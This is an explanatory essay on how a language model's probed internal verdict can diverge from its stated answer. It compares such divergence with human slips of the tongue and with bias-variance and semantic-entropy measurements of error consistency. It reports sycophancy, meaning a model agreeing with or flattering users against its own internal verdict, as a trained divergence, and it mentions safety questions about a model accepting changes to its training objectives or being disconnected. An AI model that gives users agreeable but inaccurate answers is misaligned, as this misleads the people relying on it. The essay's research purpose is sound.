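# Systematic and random divergence between what a language model represents and what it says

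## Slips, performance errors and a model's internal state

A slip is an utterance or action that departs from what the speaker or agent was set to produce, such as calling a son by his sibling's name or swapping the sounds of two words. Linguists have published collections of slips since the 1890s, and psychologists use them as evidence of how people plan and carry out what they do. Language models can produce errors that look similar. While a model processes a question, its internal activity can indicate one answer while its output gives another. How similar these errors are to slips depends partly on whether an error that happens reliably, and always in the same direction, can count as a slip.

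In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) describes a slip he made while leading a conference discussion on the representation of knowledge. He said that one talk told the audience nothing of the "reputation", paused, and corrected the word to "representation". Norman grants that he had doubts about the speaker's reputation, which would suit a Freudian interpretation. But he also points out that the two words begin and end alike and are the same part of speech, so either one fitted the sentence. He concludes that most slips have several causes at once.

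*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked whether Sting, the singer, is a police officer. The model gives a high probability to "yes", but a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal activity, rates "no" as more likely. Norman showed that he had the right word available by correcting himself, whereas the only sign of a "no" in the Sting example comes from the researchers' probe.

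### Competence, performance and two kinds of error

Much of the vocabulary for such errors comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. People who know their language perfectly well still make false starts, break its rules and change plan mid-sentence. A performance error is a failure to carry out what one knows or intends, while a competence error follows from the rules or knowledge that the speaker actually has. For example, a small child who always says "goed" is following a rule that differs from the adult one, so the error is one of competence. If a tired adult who knows the word "went" says "goed" once, that is a performance error.

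Chomsky set performance errors aside because he was studying an ideal speaker, unaffected by memory limits and distraction. He nevertheless described errors in applying one's knowledge as "random or characteristic". He did not develop the remark, but it shows that the text that established the distinction between competence and performance already allowed for performance errors typical of a speaker or a situation, and nothing in his definition of performance requires its errors to be random.

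Psychologists who study accidents draw a related distinction, based on where things went wrong between intention and outcome. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), first excludes involuntary movements, which don't count as errors because the person did not intend to act. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, Reason calls the error a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan was at fault, and he calls the error a mistake. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. Adjusting an antibiotic dose with the wrong formula is a mistake, as is a junior doctor's failure to adjust a dose because he does not know that patients with kidney disease need it.

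Norman defines a slip in nearly the same way, as the performance of an action that the person did not intend, and adds a mechanism. An intention activates a schema, an organised unit of memory that can direct action. That schema activates others for the parts of the task, and each is triggered when circumstances match its conditions well enough. For example, someone may intend to drive to a fish shop along a route that is mostly the same as the route home. The schema for the turn-off to the shop needs to be active at the right junction. If its activation is too weak, the driver follows the better-practised route and goes home instead.

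Norman excludes from slips any error in choosing goals, making decisions or solving problems, which roughly matches Reason's line between slips and mistakes. But Norman counts some misjudgments of the situation as slips, so the border is less tidy than "right plan, wrong execution" suggests. In his example, a user of an experimental text editor who typed the word "edit" in command mode, meaning to insert it into a manuscript, would destroy the whole manuscript. The user typed what they intended to type but was wrong about what state the machine was in.

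In *Agency and Mistakes*, the philosopher Santiago Amaya describes the same contrast in terms of attitudes, meaning a person's beliefs, desires and intentions. Some mistakes come from a faulty attitude, such as a false belief about where a plane is heading. In a performance mistake, the attitudes may all be in order. For example, someone decides to have a milkshake for lunch, leaves the office thinking about work, and walks out of habit to the usual salad bar. Neither the plan nor the habit was bad, and the person never changed their mind.

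The central case in Amaya's *Out of Habit* is the killing of Oscar Grant in Oakland in January 2009. The police officer Johannes Mehserle warned Grant that he would use his taser, but drew his gun instead and killed him. The prosecution argued that the killing was intentional. Amaya, working from the court record, treats it as a slip, though he rejects the defence's description of it as a mere accident. Mehserle had rehearsed drawing the gun for many hours and the taser for only a few. On Amaya's reading, he meant to use the taser but followed the rehearsed routine for drawing the gun. Amaya contrasts this with a Chicago officer who used a taser on a man because he mistook a diabetic seizure for an attack. That officer acted on a false belief but did what he meant to do, so he did not slip.

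On this account, training can cause a slip, which matters for any comparison with models. The account also applies to speech, since Amaya treats speaking as a paradigmatic form of acting in *Slip-Proof Actions*. But it presupposes an agent whose action fails to match an intention, and it is far from clear what in a language model would count as that intention.

### The claim that slips are unsystematic

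The claim can be traced to research on language learning. In "The Significance of Learners' Errors" (1967), the applied linguist S. Pit Corder argued that when a learner repeatedly produces the same wrong form, the error is evidence of the system the learner is using, a provisional grammar of the new language. He excluded slips of the tongue and the effects of tiredness or strong emotion because they don't reveal that system. He called these "mistakes" and kept the word "errors" for the rest. (His "mistake" is close to Reason's "slip" and almost the opposite of Reason's "mistake".) Performance errors, he wrote, are characteristically unsystematic and competence errors systematic. He supported this with a remark by the psychologist George Miller that it would be meaningless to state rules for making mistakes.

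Miller's remark is persuasive partly because "systematic" can mean two things. It can mean that an error follows from the speaker's rules. No performance error is systematic in that sense, more or less by definition, since an error that followed from the rules would be a competence error. It can also mean that an error recurs predictably, and whether performance errors do that is a matter for observation. For example, a person can say the same wrong name every week without having a rule that calls for it.

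Corder qualified the criterion. He observed that speakers are usually aware of their slips immediately and can correct them with some confidence, which gives a way to identify slips that doesn't depend on frequency. *How Systematic and Random Are Errors and Mistakes* (2014), a conference paper on learners of French, reports that Ellis proposed a test in 1997 in which learners edit their own work. Anything they can correct counts as a mistake in Corder's sense, and anything they can't counts as an error. The paper compares how systematic the learners' wrong forms are with whether the learners could correct them. This comparison is only worth making if a learner might get something wrong consistently and still be able to fix it.

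The psychology of error gives some reason to take the correction test seriously. Norman argues that a person who begins a slip and then catches it must have a monitoring mechanism separate from whatever selects and executes the act. The mechanism needs a standard to check the action against, and in a slip that standard is the person's intention. When the plan itself is wrong, the action matches it and the mechanism detects no error. This fits Reason's observation, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can go unnoticed for long periods.

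Corder also conceded that an error may look random only because nobody has yet found its system. Calling an error random therefore partly describes how much the investigator knows. Applied strictly, the criterion would turn some slips into competence errors each time psychologists found a regularity in them, and a complete theory of slips would reclassify them all. Psychologists have not drawn that conclusion. Reason lists the belief that errors are random among the myths about them, and he describes absent-minded slips as systematic but still classes them as failures of execution.

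### How a model gets from internal state to word

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates each token's list using the tokens before it, so the list at the end of a question comes to carry information about the whole question. These numbers are the model's activations, and their pattern while the model processes a text is its internal state, or representation. In GPT2-XL, one of the two older models in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the state at each token is 1,600 numbers per layer.

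The readout is the last stretch, from internal state to emitted word. The model takes the final layer's numbers at the last token and combines them, using fixed weights that it acquired in training, into one score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT2-XL has about 50,000 tokens and so computes about 50,000 scores. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

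p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose that "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 1, and every other token scores so low that one can ignore it. At a temperature of 1, "yes" gets a probability of about 73% and "no" about 27%. At a temperature of 0.5 the gap widens to about 88% against 12%.

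The program then chooses a token. If it always takes the most probable one, this model answers "yes" every time. If it instead draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the model answers "no" in roughly one run out of four at a temperature of 1. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the procedure for the next one.

A wrong word can come out of the readout because the random draw lands on it even though the scores favour the right answer, or because the scores themselves favour the wrong answer. The Sting example is of the second kind. Liu and colleagues queried their models by comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers, without drawing any word at random, so an unlucky draw cannot explain the mismatch.

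### What a probe reads, and what it leaves open

To build a probe, researchers collect questions with answers labelled correct or incorrect. They run each question-answer pair through the model, record the activations, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations alone. In a linear probe, the kind that Liu and colleagues used, the classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Fitting the probe does not change the model's own weights. For a new question, the answer that the probe rates as more probable is called, for convenience, the model's internal verdict. Philosophers and researchers dispute whether such a verdict counts as a belief.

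A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain information about the right answer. As Liu and colleagues caution, it does not show that the model uses that information to produce its output. Researchers train the probe on labels they supply, and it can rely on any combination of activations that correlates with correctness, including one that has little influence on the word scores. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing or altering the relevant part of the activations and checking whether the output changes. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the model may use information that a simple probe cannot detect.

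A probe and a model's output are also less directly comparable than a thought and the words meant to express it. Liu and colleagues' probe reads the internal state after the model has processed the question together with a candidate answer, whereas the model's own answer probabilities depend on the question alone. The probe was also trained on many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. Their probes were more accurate than the models' answers on average, but in most disagreements either the probe or the model had low confidence, so the confident contradiction in the Sting example is not typical.

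### Consistency as the point at issue

A divergence is a mismatch between a model's internal verdict and its output. It is random if its occurrence and direction vary across repeats of the same case, and systematic if it recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. Some systematic divergences, called trained divergences, exist because training rewarded the diverging output. The usual example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user in ways that make its answers less accurate.

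On a strict reading of Corder's criterion, a consistent divergence is not a slip, so a model that reliably answers "yes" against an internal verdict of "no" is showing its competence. Norman, Reason and Amaya define slips without mentioning frequency. On their definitions, whether a divergence is a slip depends on whether the output departs from what the speaker was set to produce. Amaya counts as a slip his father's long-standing habit of calling him by the name of the father's own youngest sibling, because his father meant to call his son and knew his son's name. It is harder to say what a model is set to produce. The standard could be, among other things, its internal verdict, the accurate answer that its developers wanted, or the output that training actually rewarded. If it is the rewarded output, a trained divergence does not depart from the standard and is not a slip.

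## How systematic and random divergence are told apart

Whatever one takes a model to be set to produce, one can find out how consistently it departs from that standard by asking it the same question many times. Statisticians split the error in such a set of answers into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of the individual answers around their own average. If one measures error as a squared distance, and the right answer is not in doubt, the parts add up exactly:

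error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a researcher asks a model a yes/no question 30 times and scores each answer 0 if right and 1 if wrong. If the model is wrong in a fraction p of the runs, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). With 6 wrong answers, the error of 0.2 splits into 0.04 of squared bias and 0.16 of variance. With 27 wrong answers, the error of 0.9 splits into 0.81 and 0.09. The squared bias is the chance that two independent runs are both wrong, and the variance is the chance that the first is wrong and the second right.

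Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this split to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Over a set of questions,

error-incoherence = (sum of the variances) / (sum of the errors).

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means every error is a departure from its average behaviour. For a single yes/no question, the value is 1 − p, where p is the error rate, so it gives no further information. Over many questions, however, models with the same error rate can have different values. For example, two models might each give 20% wrong answers. If one is always wrong on the same fifth of the questions and always right on the rest, its error-incoherence is 0. If the other is wrong in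 a fifth of the runs on every question, its error-incoherence is 0.8.

### Reasoning length and model size

Researchers traditionally estimate bias and variance by training a model several times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one trained model the same question repeatedly, so the variance came from whatever changed at the time of answering. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all models from 2025 that can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), programming problems checked by automatic tests (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. They collected at least 30 samples per question.

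On all of these tasks, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, even if hard questions produce both long reasoning and erratic answers. When the researchers divided the samples for each GPQA question at the median length, the longer samples had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. The same held for SWE-bench when they divided the runs by number of actions. The comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, since a model might reason longer on runs that have already gone wrong. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

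The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the task. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On the hardest questions, both bias and variance shrank with size, but bias shrank faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

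Averaging repeated answers is a direct way to separate the two kinds of error, because it reduces random error but not systematic error. With o4-mini on GPQA, the researchers drew 320 answers per question and averaged the stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size and the bias did not change, as theory predicts. In the example with 6 wrong answers out of 30, averaging groups of 16 would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.01 and leave the squared bias at 0.04. The random share of the error would fall from 80% to 20%.

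From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems on complex tasks will fail inconsistently more often than they will fail by pursuing a stable wrong goal. One of their caveats matters more for trained divergences than this prediction does. They divide bias into two parts, the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was small on their tasks, but worry that where it isn't, it would come to dominate the error as models improve. Sycophancy may belong to this second part, because training may have rewarded agreement where the developers wanted accuracy. A high share of variance in the errors on science questions is therefore weak evidence about how consistent sycophantic answers will be.

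### Using the internal verdict as the standard

To measure divergence instead of error, the researcher has to compare the output with the model's internal verdict rather than the correct answer. In each run, the researcher reads the verdict with a probe, records the output, and scores the run 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. If they differ in a fraction q of the runs, the same arithmetic as before splits the total divergence, q, into a systematic part, q², and a random part, q(1 − q).

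Divergence is measured against the model's internal verdict rather than the correct answer, so an error is not always a divergence. A model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" in each of 30 runs, which is a systematic error. It is also a systematic divergence if the model's internal verdict is Canberra, but not if the verdict is Sydney. A model can also diverge without making an error, when the verdict is wrong and the output happens to be right.

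If the researcher reads the verdict at the end of the question, before the program has drawn any word at random, the same prompt produces the same activations and so the same verdict in every run. Any variation in the answers then arises later. But if the model first writes out a chain of reasoning, each run produces a different text, and the model reaches the answer in a different internal state. Its verdict may then be Canberra in one run and Sydney in the next. If the output matched the verdict each time, the answers would vary a great deal without any divergence. Hägele and colleagues found that long reasoning makes errors less consistent, but they scored only what the models produced, so their finding doesn't show whether the verdicts or the readout varied.

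Faults in the probe can also look like systematic divergence, even in a model whose output always matches its state. A trained probe is a fixed formula, so it gives the same reading whenever the activations are the same. If it misreads a question once, it will misread it in every run of the same prompt. Averaging over 30 runs reduces random measurement error but not this kind. Before calling a divergence systematic, one would want at least a probe that is confident on the question.

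### What one holds fixed

A systematic divergence recurs "under the same conditions", so classifying a divergence depends heavily on which conditions one counts. A model might always give in when the user asserts something false and otherwise always be right, while its internal verdict is correct throughout. If 10% of the prompts contain a false assertion, and a researcher pools all the prompts without recording what the user said, the model is wrong in 10% of the runs and its error is 0.10. Squared bias accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of that error and variance for 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so by this measure 90% of the error is random.

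Now the researcher sorts the prompts by whether they contain a false assertion. On the prompts that do, the model is always wrong, so the error and squared bias are both 1 and the variance is 0. On the rest, all three are 0. The model's behaviour is the same as in the first calculation, and the total error, weighted by group size, is still 0.10, but all of it is now bias.

This happens because the pooled variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.09. Sorting the runs by a further condition moves the second term out of the variance and into the squared bias. So, on average, recording more of the conditions either lowers the random share of an error or leaves it unchanged. This quantifies Corder's concession that an error may look random because nobody has yet found its system.

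For GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues took 30 samples per question, 3 with each of 10 different sets of worked examples placed before the question. Suppose a model were always wrong after three of these sets and always right after the other seven. Its pooled error of 0.30 would split into 0.09 of squared bias and 0.21 of variance, so 70% of the error would count as incoherent, although the model responded consistently to each set. One can't tell from the pooled score how much of the measured variance comes from changing the examples. For the safety questions, they repeated the same prompt, and error-incoherence still rose with reasoning length, so that trend does not depend on changing the examples.

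They also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The models always chose the most probable token, so repeated runs from the same starting point would follow the same path and show no variance. The variance they measured presumably reflects differences between the 4,096 starting points.

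Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, keep track of the conditions explicitly. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. They compared the ratings with a statistical estimate of how much each teacher's pupils had learned, and took the squared difference as the error. A statistical model then divided the variation in these errors among the transcript, the aspect of teaching, the language model, the prompt, and combinations of them. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation. Combining several models did not help and in fact worsened the fit with pupils' learning, presumably because the models shared many of their errors. An error can thus vary from lesson to lesson and still be common to all the models. Averaging over models, like averaging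 over runs, removes only what differs between the things one averages. (The study has no probes, and its measure of learning is itself noisy, so it bears on the method more than on divergence.)

If enough conditions are counted, almost no divergence is random. A computer procedure draws each word, starting from a number called the seed. On the same hardware and software, the same prompt with the same seed will normally give the same answer, so almost every divergence recurs if the seed counts as a condition. A sensible limit is to count only conditions that carry over to new cases. This excludes the seed, because knowing that it was 17 predicts nothing beyond the one prompt, but includes a condition such as the user asserting something false, which predicts what the model will do on untried questions. A researcher can check whether a condition carries over by finding it in one set of prompts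 and testing it on another.

The conditions should also include the settings of the readout. Take again the model that gives "yes" a probability of 73%, and suppose its internal verdict is "no". If the program draws at random, the output diverges in 73% of runs, and by the formula 27% of that divergence is random. If the program always takes the most probable token, the output diverges in every run and none of the divergence is random, even though the scores inside the model are the same.

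### When, in which direction and in what form

People who call an error systematic may mean that they can predict when it will happen, which direction it will go, or exactly what form it will take. An error can be predictable in any of these ways without the others. If a driver means to go to the fish shop and ends up at home, nobody could have predicted when the mistake would happen, but anyone who knew the two routes could have predicted where it would lead. A model that gives in to users might shift toward the user's claim every time but word its agreement differently in each run.

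The bias–variance split mixes when a model errs with which wrong answer it gives. Consider a model that picks a wrong option in 60% of runs on a multiple-choice question with four options, where A is correct. Its errors might all go to B, or they might be spread evenly over B, C and D. Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split based on the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer over all the options. If each answer puts all the probability on one option, the total error is 1.2 in both cases. When the errors all go to B, the squared bias is 0.72 and the variance 0.48, so 40% of the error counts as random. When they are spread out, the squared bias is 0.48 and the variance 0.72, so 60% counts as random. Erring consistently toward one option therefore lowers the share of error counted as random, but doesn't eliminate it,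 because the model still alternates between right and wrong answers.

The same formula barely reflects the direction of errors when they are rare. Suppose the model is right in 90% of runs and picks B in the other 10%, never C or D. The formula counts 90% of its error as random, even though anyone who knew the model was about to go wrong could predict the wrong answer with certainty. Most human slips are also rare, so the formula would count nearly all of them as random, however regular their direction. To find out whether rare errors have a pattern, one has to look only at the wrong answers and measure how often they err in the same direction.

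Yes/no questions also need care, because each has only one possible wrong answer. A pattern shows up only over many questions, for example if nearly all the wrong answers are "no". That could happen if a model's cut-off between "yes" and "no" were slightly off, even if chance decided which borderline questions it got wrong on a given day. A researcher could then predict the direction of a batch of errors without being able to predict when any one of them will occur.

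The form of an error is the hardest of the three to score because the scorer has to decide which differences in wording matter. Hägele and colleagues avoid this problem in most of their tests by using answers that a program can check. When they asked the safety questions in open-ended form, Sonnet 4 responded differently in almost every run to a question about being disconnected. They had no correct text to compare the responses with, so they could measure the scatter but not the bias.

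### Errors that go together across tasks

Psychologists faced a similar problem with human reasoning, though they could not rerun a person 30 times as one can a model. Many people give answers that break the rules of logic or probability. Some philosophers and psychologists defended human rationality by calling these answers performance errors, meaning momentary lapses by people who know how to reason. In *Individual differences in reasoning*, Stanovich and West (2001) proposed a test of the strong version of this defence, which holds that all such answers are lapses. They argued that if every wrong answer comes from a passing distraction, people's scores on different tasks should be practically uncorrelated.

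In one of their tasks, people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, and few people get it right. In another, people judge whether a hard-to-believe conclusion follows from its premises, for example whether "whales walk" follows from "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals". Other tasks deal with statistical evidence, hypothesis testing, and the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome.

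In two studies, Stanovich and West found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between scores on reasoning tasks. The correlations were higher after correcting for the tests' unreliability. In an earlier experiment with four kinds of task, every pair of scores correlated significantly except statistical reasoning and argument evaluation, according to a review by Hitcock (2000). Stanovich and West concluded that performance errors explain only a small part of the gap between how people reason and how they should.

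Their definitions partly settle the question in advance. They reserve "performance error" for passing problems and call a processing failure that would recur on a second test a "computational limitation". Under Reason's or Norman's definitions, a recurring failure to carry out one's intention could still be a slip. The correlations are evidence against the errors being passing accidents, but they leave open whether the recurring errors lie in people's knowledge or in how they use it.

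Some of the commentaries published with the article attacked the inference itself. The psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage pointed out that people differ in attention, motivation and tiredness. An attentive person will do better than an inattentive one on every task, so scores will correlate across tasks even if every error is a lapse. Earl Hunt made a similar objection about intelligence, arguing that errors could be random but more frequent in people with lower general intelligence.

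A small example shows why these objections work. Suppose one student lapses at random on 5% of questions and another on 30%. Across a group of such students, scores on any two tests will correlate well, even though nobody could predict which questions a given student will miss. The correlation reveals a stable rate of error, but not when the errors will occur. Later work does not remove the ambiguity. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that measures of rationality correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. This correlation would be expected if less able people follow worse rules, but also if they lapse more often.

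Neither reply is enough to defend the strong claim that lapses explain everything. Hoffrage preferred to look at how people reached their answers, and in his studies of probability problems he rarely found someone who used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake. He largely agreed with Stanovich and West's conclusion but thought their correlations were poor evidence for it. Another commentator, Monica Bucciarelli, had evidence for a mixture of causes. In one of her experiments, people solved the same logical problems twice, once with cut-out shapes to help them and once without, and 60% of their conclusions were logically the same both times. She attributed the consistency to memory limits and the rest to performance errors, although the shapes may have caused some of the changes.

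The same objection would apply to a correlation between tasks in language models. If models that diverge often on history questions also diverge often on medical ones, the cause could be a systematic divergence or just a higher rate of random ones. Comparing two separate runs of the same model on the same questions is more informative. Suppose the model diverges on 10 questions out of 100 in each run. If every question has the same 10% chance of divergence, only about one will show it in both runs, whereas fully systematic divergence will affect the same 10 questions each time. An overlap of five would suggest a mixture, such as 20 questions on which the model diverges half the time and 80 on which it never does.

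### Semantic entropy

A different test dispenses with the correct answer. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They let a model answer a question several times and group the answers by meaning, so that "George Eliot" and "The author was George Eliot" count as one answer. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

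H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where the sum runs over the groups. If seven answers out of ten name George Eliot and three name Jane Austen, H is about 0.61. If all ten agree, H is 0. A high value is a sign that the model's answer is arbitrary and would change with some irrelevant detail such as the seed. Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method at errors of this kind, and they set aside those that a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a falsehood from its training data.

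The restriction follows from the formula, since ten identical false answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical true ones. The later measurements by Hägele and colleagues on open safety questions have the same limit. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how far the responses lay from their average. The scatter grew with the length of the reasoning, but a model that gave the same bad response 30 times would have had a scatter of 0. Neither method would detect a trained divergence that occurs reliably. Detecting it requires comparing the answers with either the truth or a reading of the model's internal state.

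## Why ordinary slips of the tongue follow patterns

Linguists can predict a good deal about what a slip of the tongue will look like, whoever makes it, but nobody can predict when a given speaker will next make one. The philologist Rudolf Meringer, whose collections of 1895 and 1908 contain about 8,800 German slips, noted each speaker's date of birth, education, health and tiredness, as well as the time of day and the speed of speech. None of these details correlated with the kind of slip.

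In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (1971), the linguist Victoria Fromkin made the best-known case that slips of the tongue follow patterns. Over three years, she and her colleagues and friends wrote down more than 600 slips, nearly all in English. Where she could, she asked the speakers what they had been thinking of saying. She rejected the idea that "anything goes" in speech errors, though she could not yet explain exactly how they arise.

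### Regularities in collected slips

Most of the slips in Fromkin's collection involve a single consonant or vowel. One speaker said "teep a cape" for "keep a tape", and another said "odd hack" for "ad hoc". Consonants replace consonants, and vowels replace vowels. A sound also nearly always keeps its position in the syllable, so a first consonant replaces another first consonant. Fromkin found only two exceptions among her examples of sounds trading places, "whipser" for "whisper" and "aks" for "ask". The sounds that trade places also tend to be similar. The psychologist Donald MacKay scored swapped consonant pairs on four phonetic features and found that 56% differed in only one, as "b" and "p" differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate. Only 2% differed in all four.

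The result of a slip almost always obeys the sound rules of the speaker's language. Rulon Wells had proposed this in 1951 as the first law of slips. Fromkin illustrates it with "minx in spoonlight" for "sphinx in moonlight", a slip attributed to William Spooner, the Oxford clergyman after whom such exchanges are called spoonerisms. A plain exchange would have produced "sfoonlight", but English allows "sf" at the start of a word only in a few learned exceptions such as "sphere". (The example may be an invention, as many of Spooner's supposed slips probably are, but her attested examples follow the same law.)

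When speakers swap whole words, they swap nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. For example, one speaker who meant "a computer in our own laboratory" said "a laboratory in our own computer". The sentence keeps its intonation, so the main stress falls on whichever word ends up in the stressed position.

One of the most informative slips in the collection is "an arrent curgument", for "a current argument". The "c" moved from the first word to the second, and the article changed from "a" to "an" to suit "arrent", so the speaker must have chosen the form of the article after the sounds had moved. Fromkin used slips like this to work out an order of events in speaking. A speaker settles on a meaning, builds a sentence structure, assigns the stress, looks up the words, adjusts their forms to each other, and then sends commands to the muscles.

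The same example complicates the contrast between competence and performance. The "an" follows from a rule of English that the speaker knows, but no such rule moves the "c". The speaker therefore applied the grammar correctly to a phrase that already contained an error. The utterance as a whole is still a performance error, because the speaker meant to say something else.

Fromkin left open what causes a slip. She discusses a speaker who said "I really like to" before correcting it to "hate to get up in the morning". She writes that either an unconscious wish or a random error could have sent the speaker to the wrong entry in the mental dictionary. Either way, the speaker said a verb closely related to the intended one, its opposite. Another speaker said "present" for "pressure", a word that sounds similar.

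Collections of this kind depend on what listeners notice. Fromkin acknowledged that listeners miss many errors, that others occur when nobody can write them down, and that she might be inclined to hear certain kinds. She therefore did not treat her collection as a random sample. It did broadly agree with about a hundred errors that Boomer and Laver had found in tape recordings. But later measurements of the sounds themselves revealed slips that fit her description less well. Dell and Oppenheim (2012) describe consonants that lasted as long as an "s" but were voiced more like a "z". A listener with a notebook would probably have written down one or the other, so some of the regularity in the older collections may come from how listeners classified what they heard.

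### How the wrong word is selected

A model that the psychologist Gary Dell published in 1986 explains many of these patterns. It represents a speaker's vocabulary as a network. *Speech Production Models*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, describes the network as having nodes for morphemes (words and the meaningful parts of words), individual sounds, and features of sounds. Weighted connections run between them in both directions. An active node passes a proportion of its activation to its neighbours.

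A version from 1997 simulates people naming pictures, and Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim, in *Word Production*, explain how it works. It has nodes for elements of meaning, for words and for sounds. The activation of a node j at time t is roughly

a_j(t) = (1 − d) · a_j(t − 1) + Σ_i w_ij · a_i(t − 1) + noise,

where d is the share of activation that a node loses at each step, and w_ij is the strength of the connection from node i to node j. All the connections are positive, so activation falls only through decay.

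When someone sees a picture of a cat, the meaning nodes for "cat" receive a jolt of activation, which spreads to the word "cat". Some also reaches "dog" and "rat", which share some of its meaning. The word "cat" then activates its sounds, and these pass activation back up to other words that contain them, such as "mat" and "rat". After a fixed time, the model selects the most active word of the right grammatical class, in this case a noun, which is why nouns replace nouns. The selected word gets a second, larger jolt, activation spreads again, and the model selects the most active sounds. An error at the first selection produces another word, such as "dog", while an error at the second usually produces a non-word, such as "cag", or a similar-sounding word, such as "mat".

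Noise can make the wrong word more active than the right one. Suppose that when the time is up, "cat" has an average activation of 1.0, "dog" 0.6 and "pen" 0.2, and that the noise in each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.14. "Dog" will then be more active than "cat" in about 2% of attempts, and "pen" in fewer than one in 30,000. The noise is the same for every word and is as likely to raise an activation as to lower it, but nearly all the errors are "dog" because its average activation is closer to that of "cat".

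Leftover activation has a similar effect. Activation decays gradually, so other nodes still hold some of it when the model selects a word's sounds. In connected speech, the interfering sound may come from a word just spoken, as when one of Fromkin's speakers said "gave the goy" for "gave the boy". More often it comes from a word still to be spoken, as in "cuff of coffee" for "cup of coffee".

In the language models described earlier, the only randomness is in the final step, when the program draws a word. Dell's model always picks the most active unit, and the randomness is in the activations.

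Evidence suggests that competing words are active even when people speak correctly. Peterson and Savoy (1998) had people name pictures, and on some trials interrupted them with a printed word to read aloud. When the picture showed a couch, people read "soda" faster than an unrelated word, presumably because "sofa" had become active along with its sounds. Yet they nearly always called the object a couch. The effect appeared when the printed word followed the picture by 150 milliseconds, but not when it followed by 50. On this evidence, the competing word is already active, though people usually don't say it, so a slip doesn't require a special process to create the wrong word.

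A rival model, WEAVER++, checks that each word it selects names the intended concept, so it makes no errors unless one assumes that the check sometimes fails. Its designers, Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, argued in 1999 that a theory of speaking should be tested mainly against normal speech rather than rare errors. That is a fair objection to using slips as the main evidence about how people speak. It matters less to whether slips follow patterns, since both camps accept that they do.

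### Producing slips on demand

Collected slips can't show what a speaker would have said under slightly different conditions. Baars, Motley and MacKay therefore introduced an experimental method in 1975, now known as SLIP, for "spoonerisms of laboratory-induced predisposition". The participant silently reads word pairs shown one at a time on a screen. Every so often, an unpredictable signal prompts the participant to say the last pair aloud immediately.

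In the sequence "dust ball", "dead bug", "doll bed", "barn door", the words in the first three pairs begin with "d" and then "b", and the last pair reverses that order. When the signal comes after "barn door", a participant used to the earlier order will sometimes say "darn bore". The researchers therefore choose in advance when the slip can occur and its exact wording.

Even so, most attempts to induce a spoonerism fail. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, tested 32 German-speaking students. Each word pair stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds, with 1.3 seconds between pairs, and each target followed one to four pairs with the opposite initials. Each participant saw 304 targets and produced about two spoonerisms on average, a rate of 0.67%. Another laboratory obtained about 1%, and a third obtained 10%, but the third counted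 partial spoonerisms and had picked participants who were prone to them.

When the error in the German experiment is pooled over all the targets, 99.3% of it would count as random on the measure Hägele and colleagues used, even though the experimenters knew in advance which spoonerism to expect from each target.

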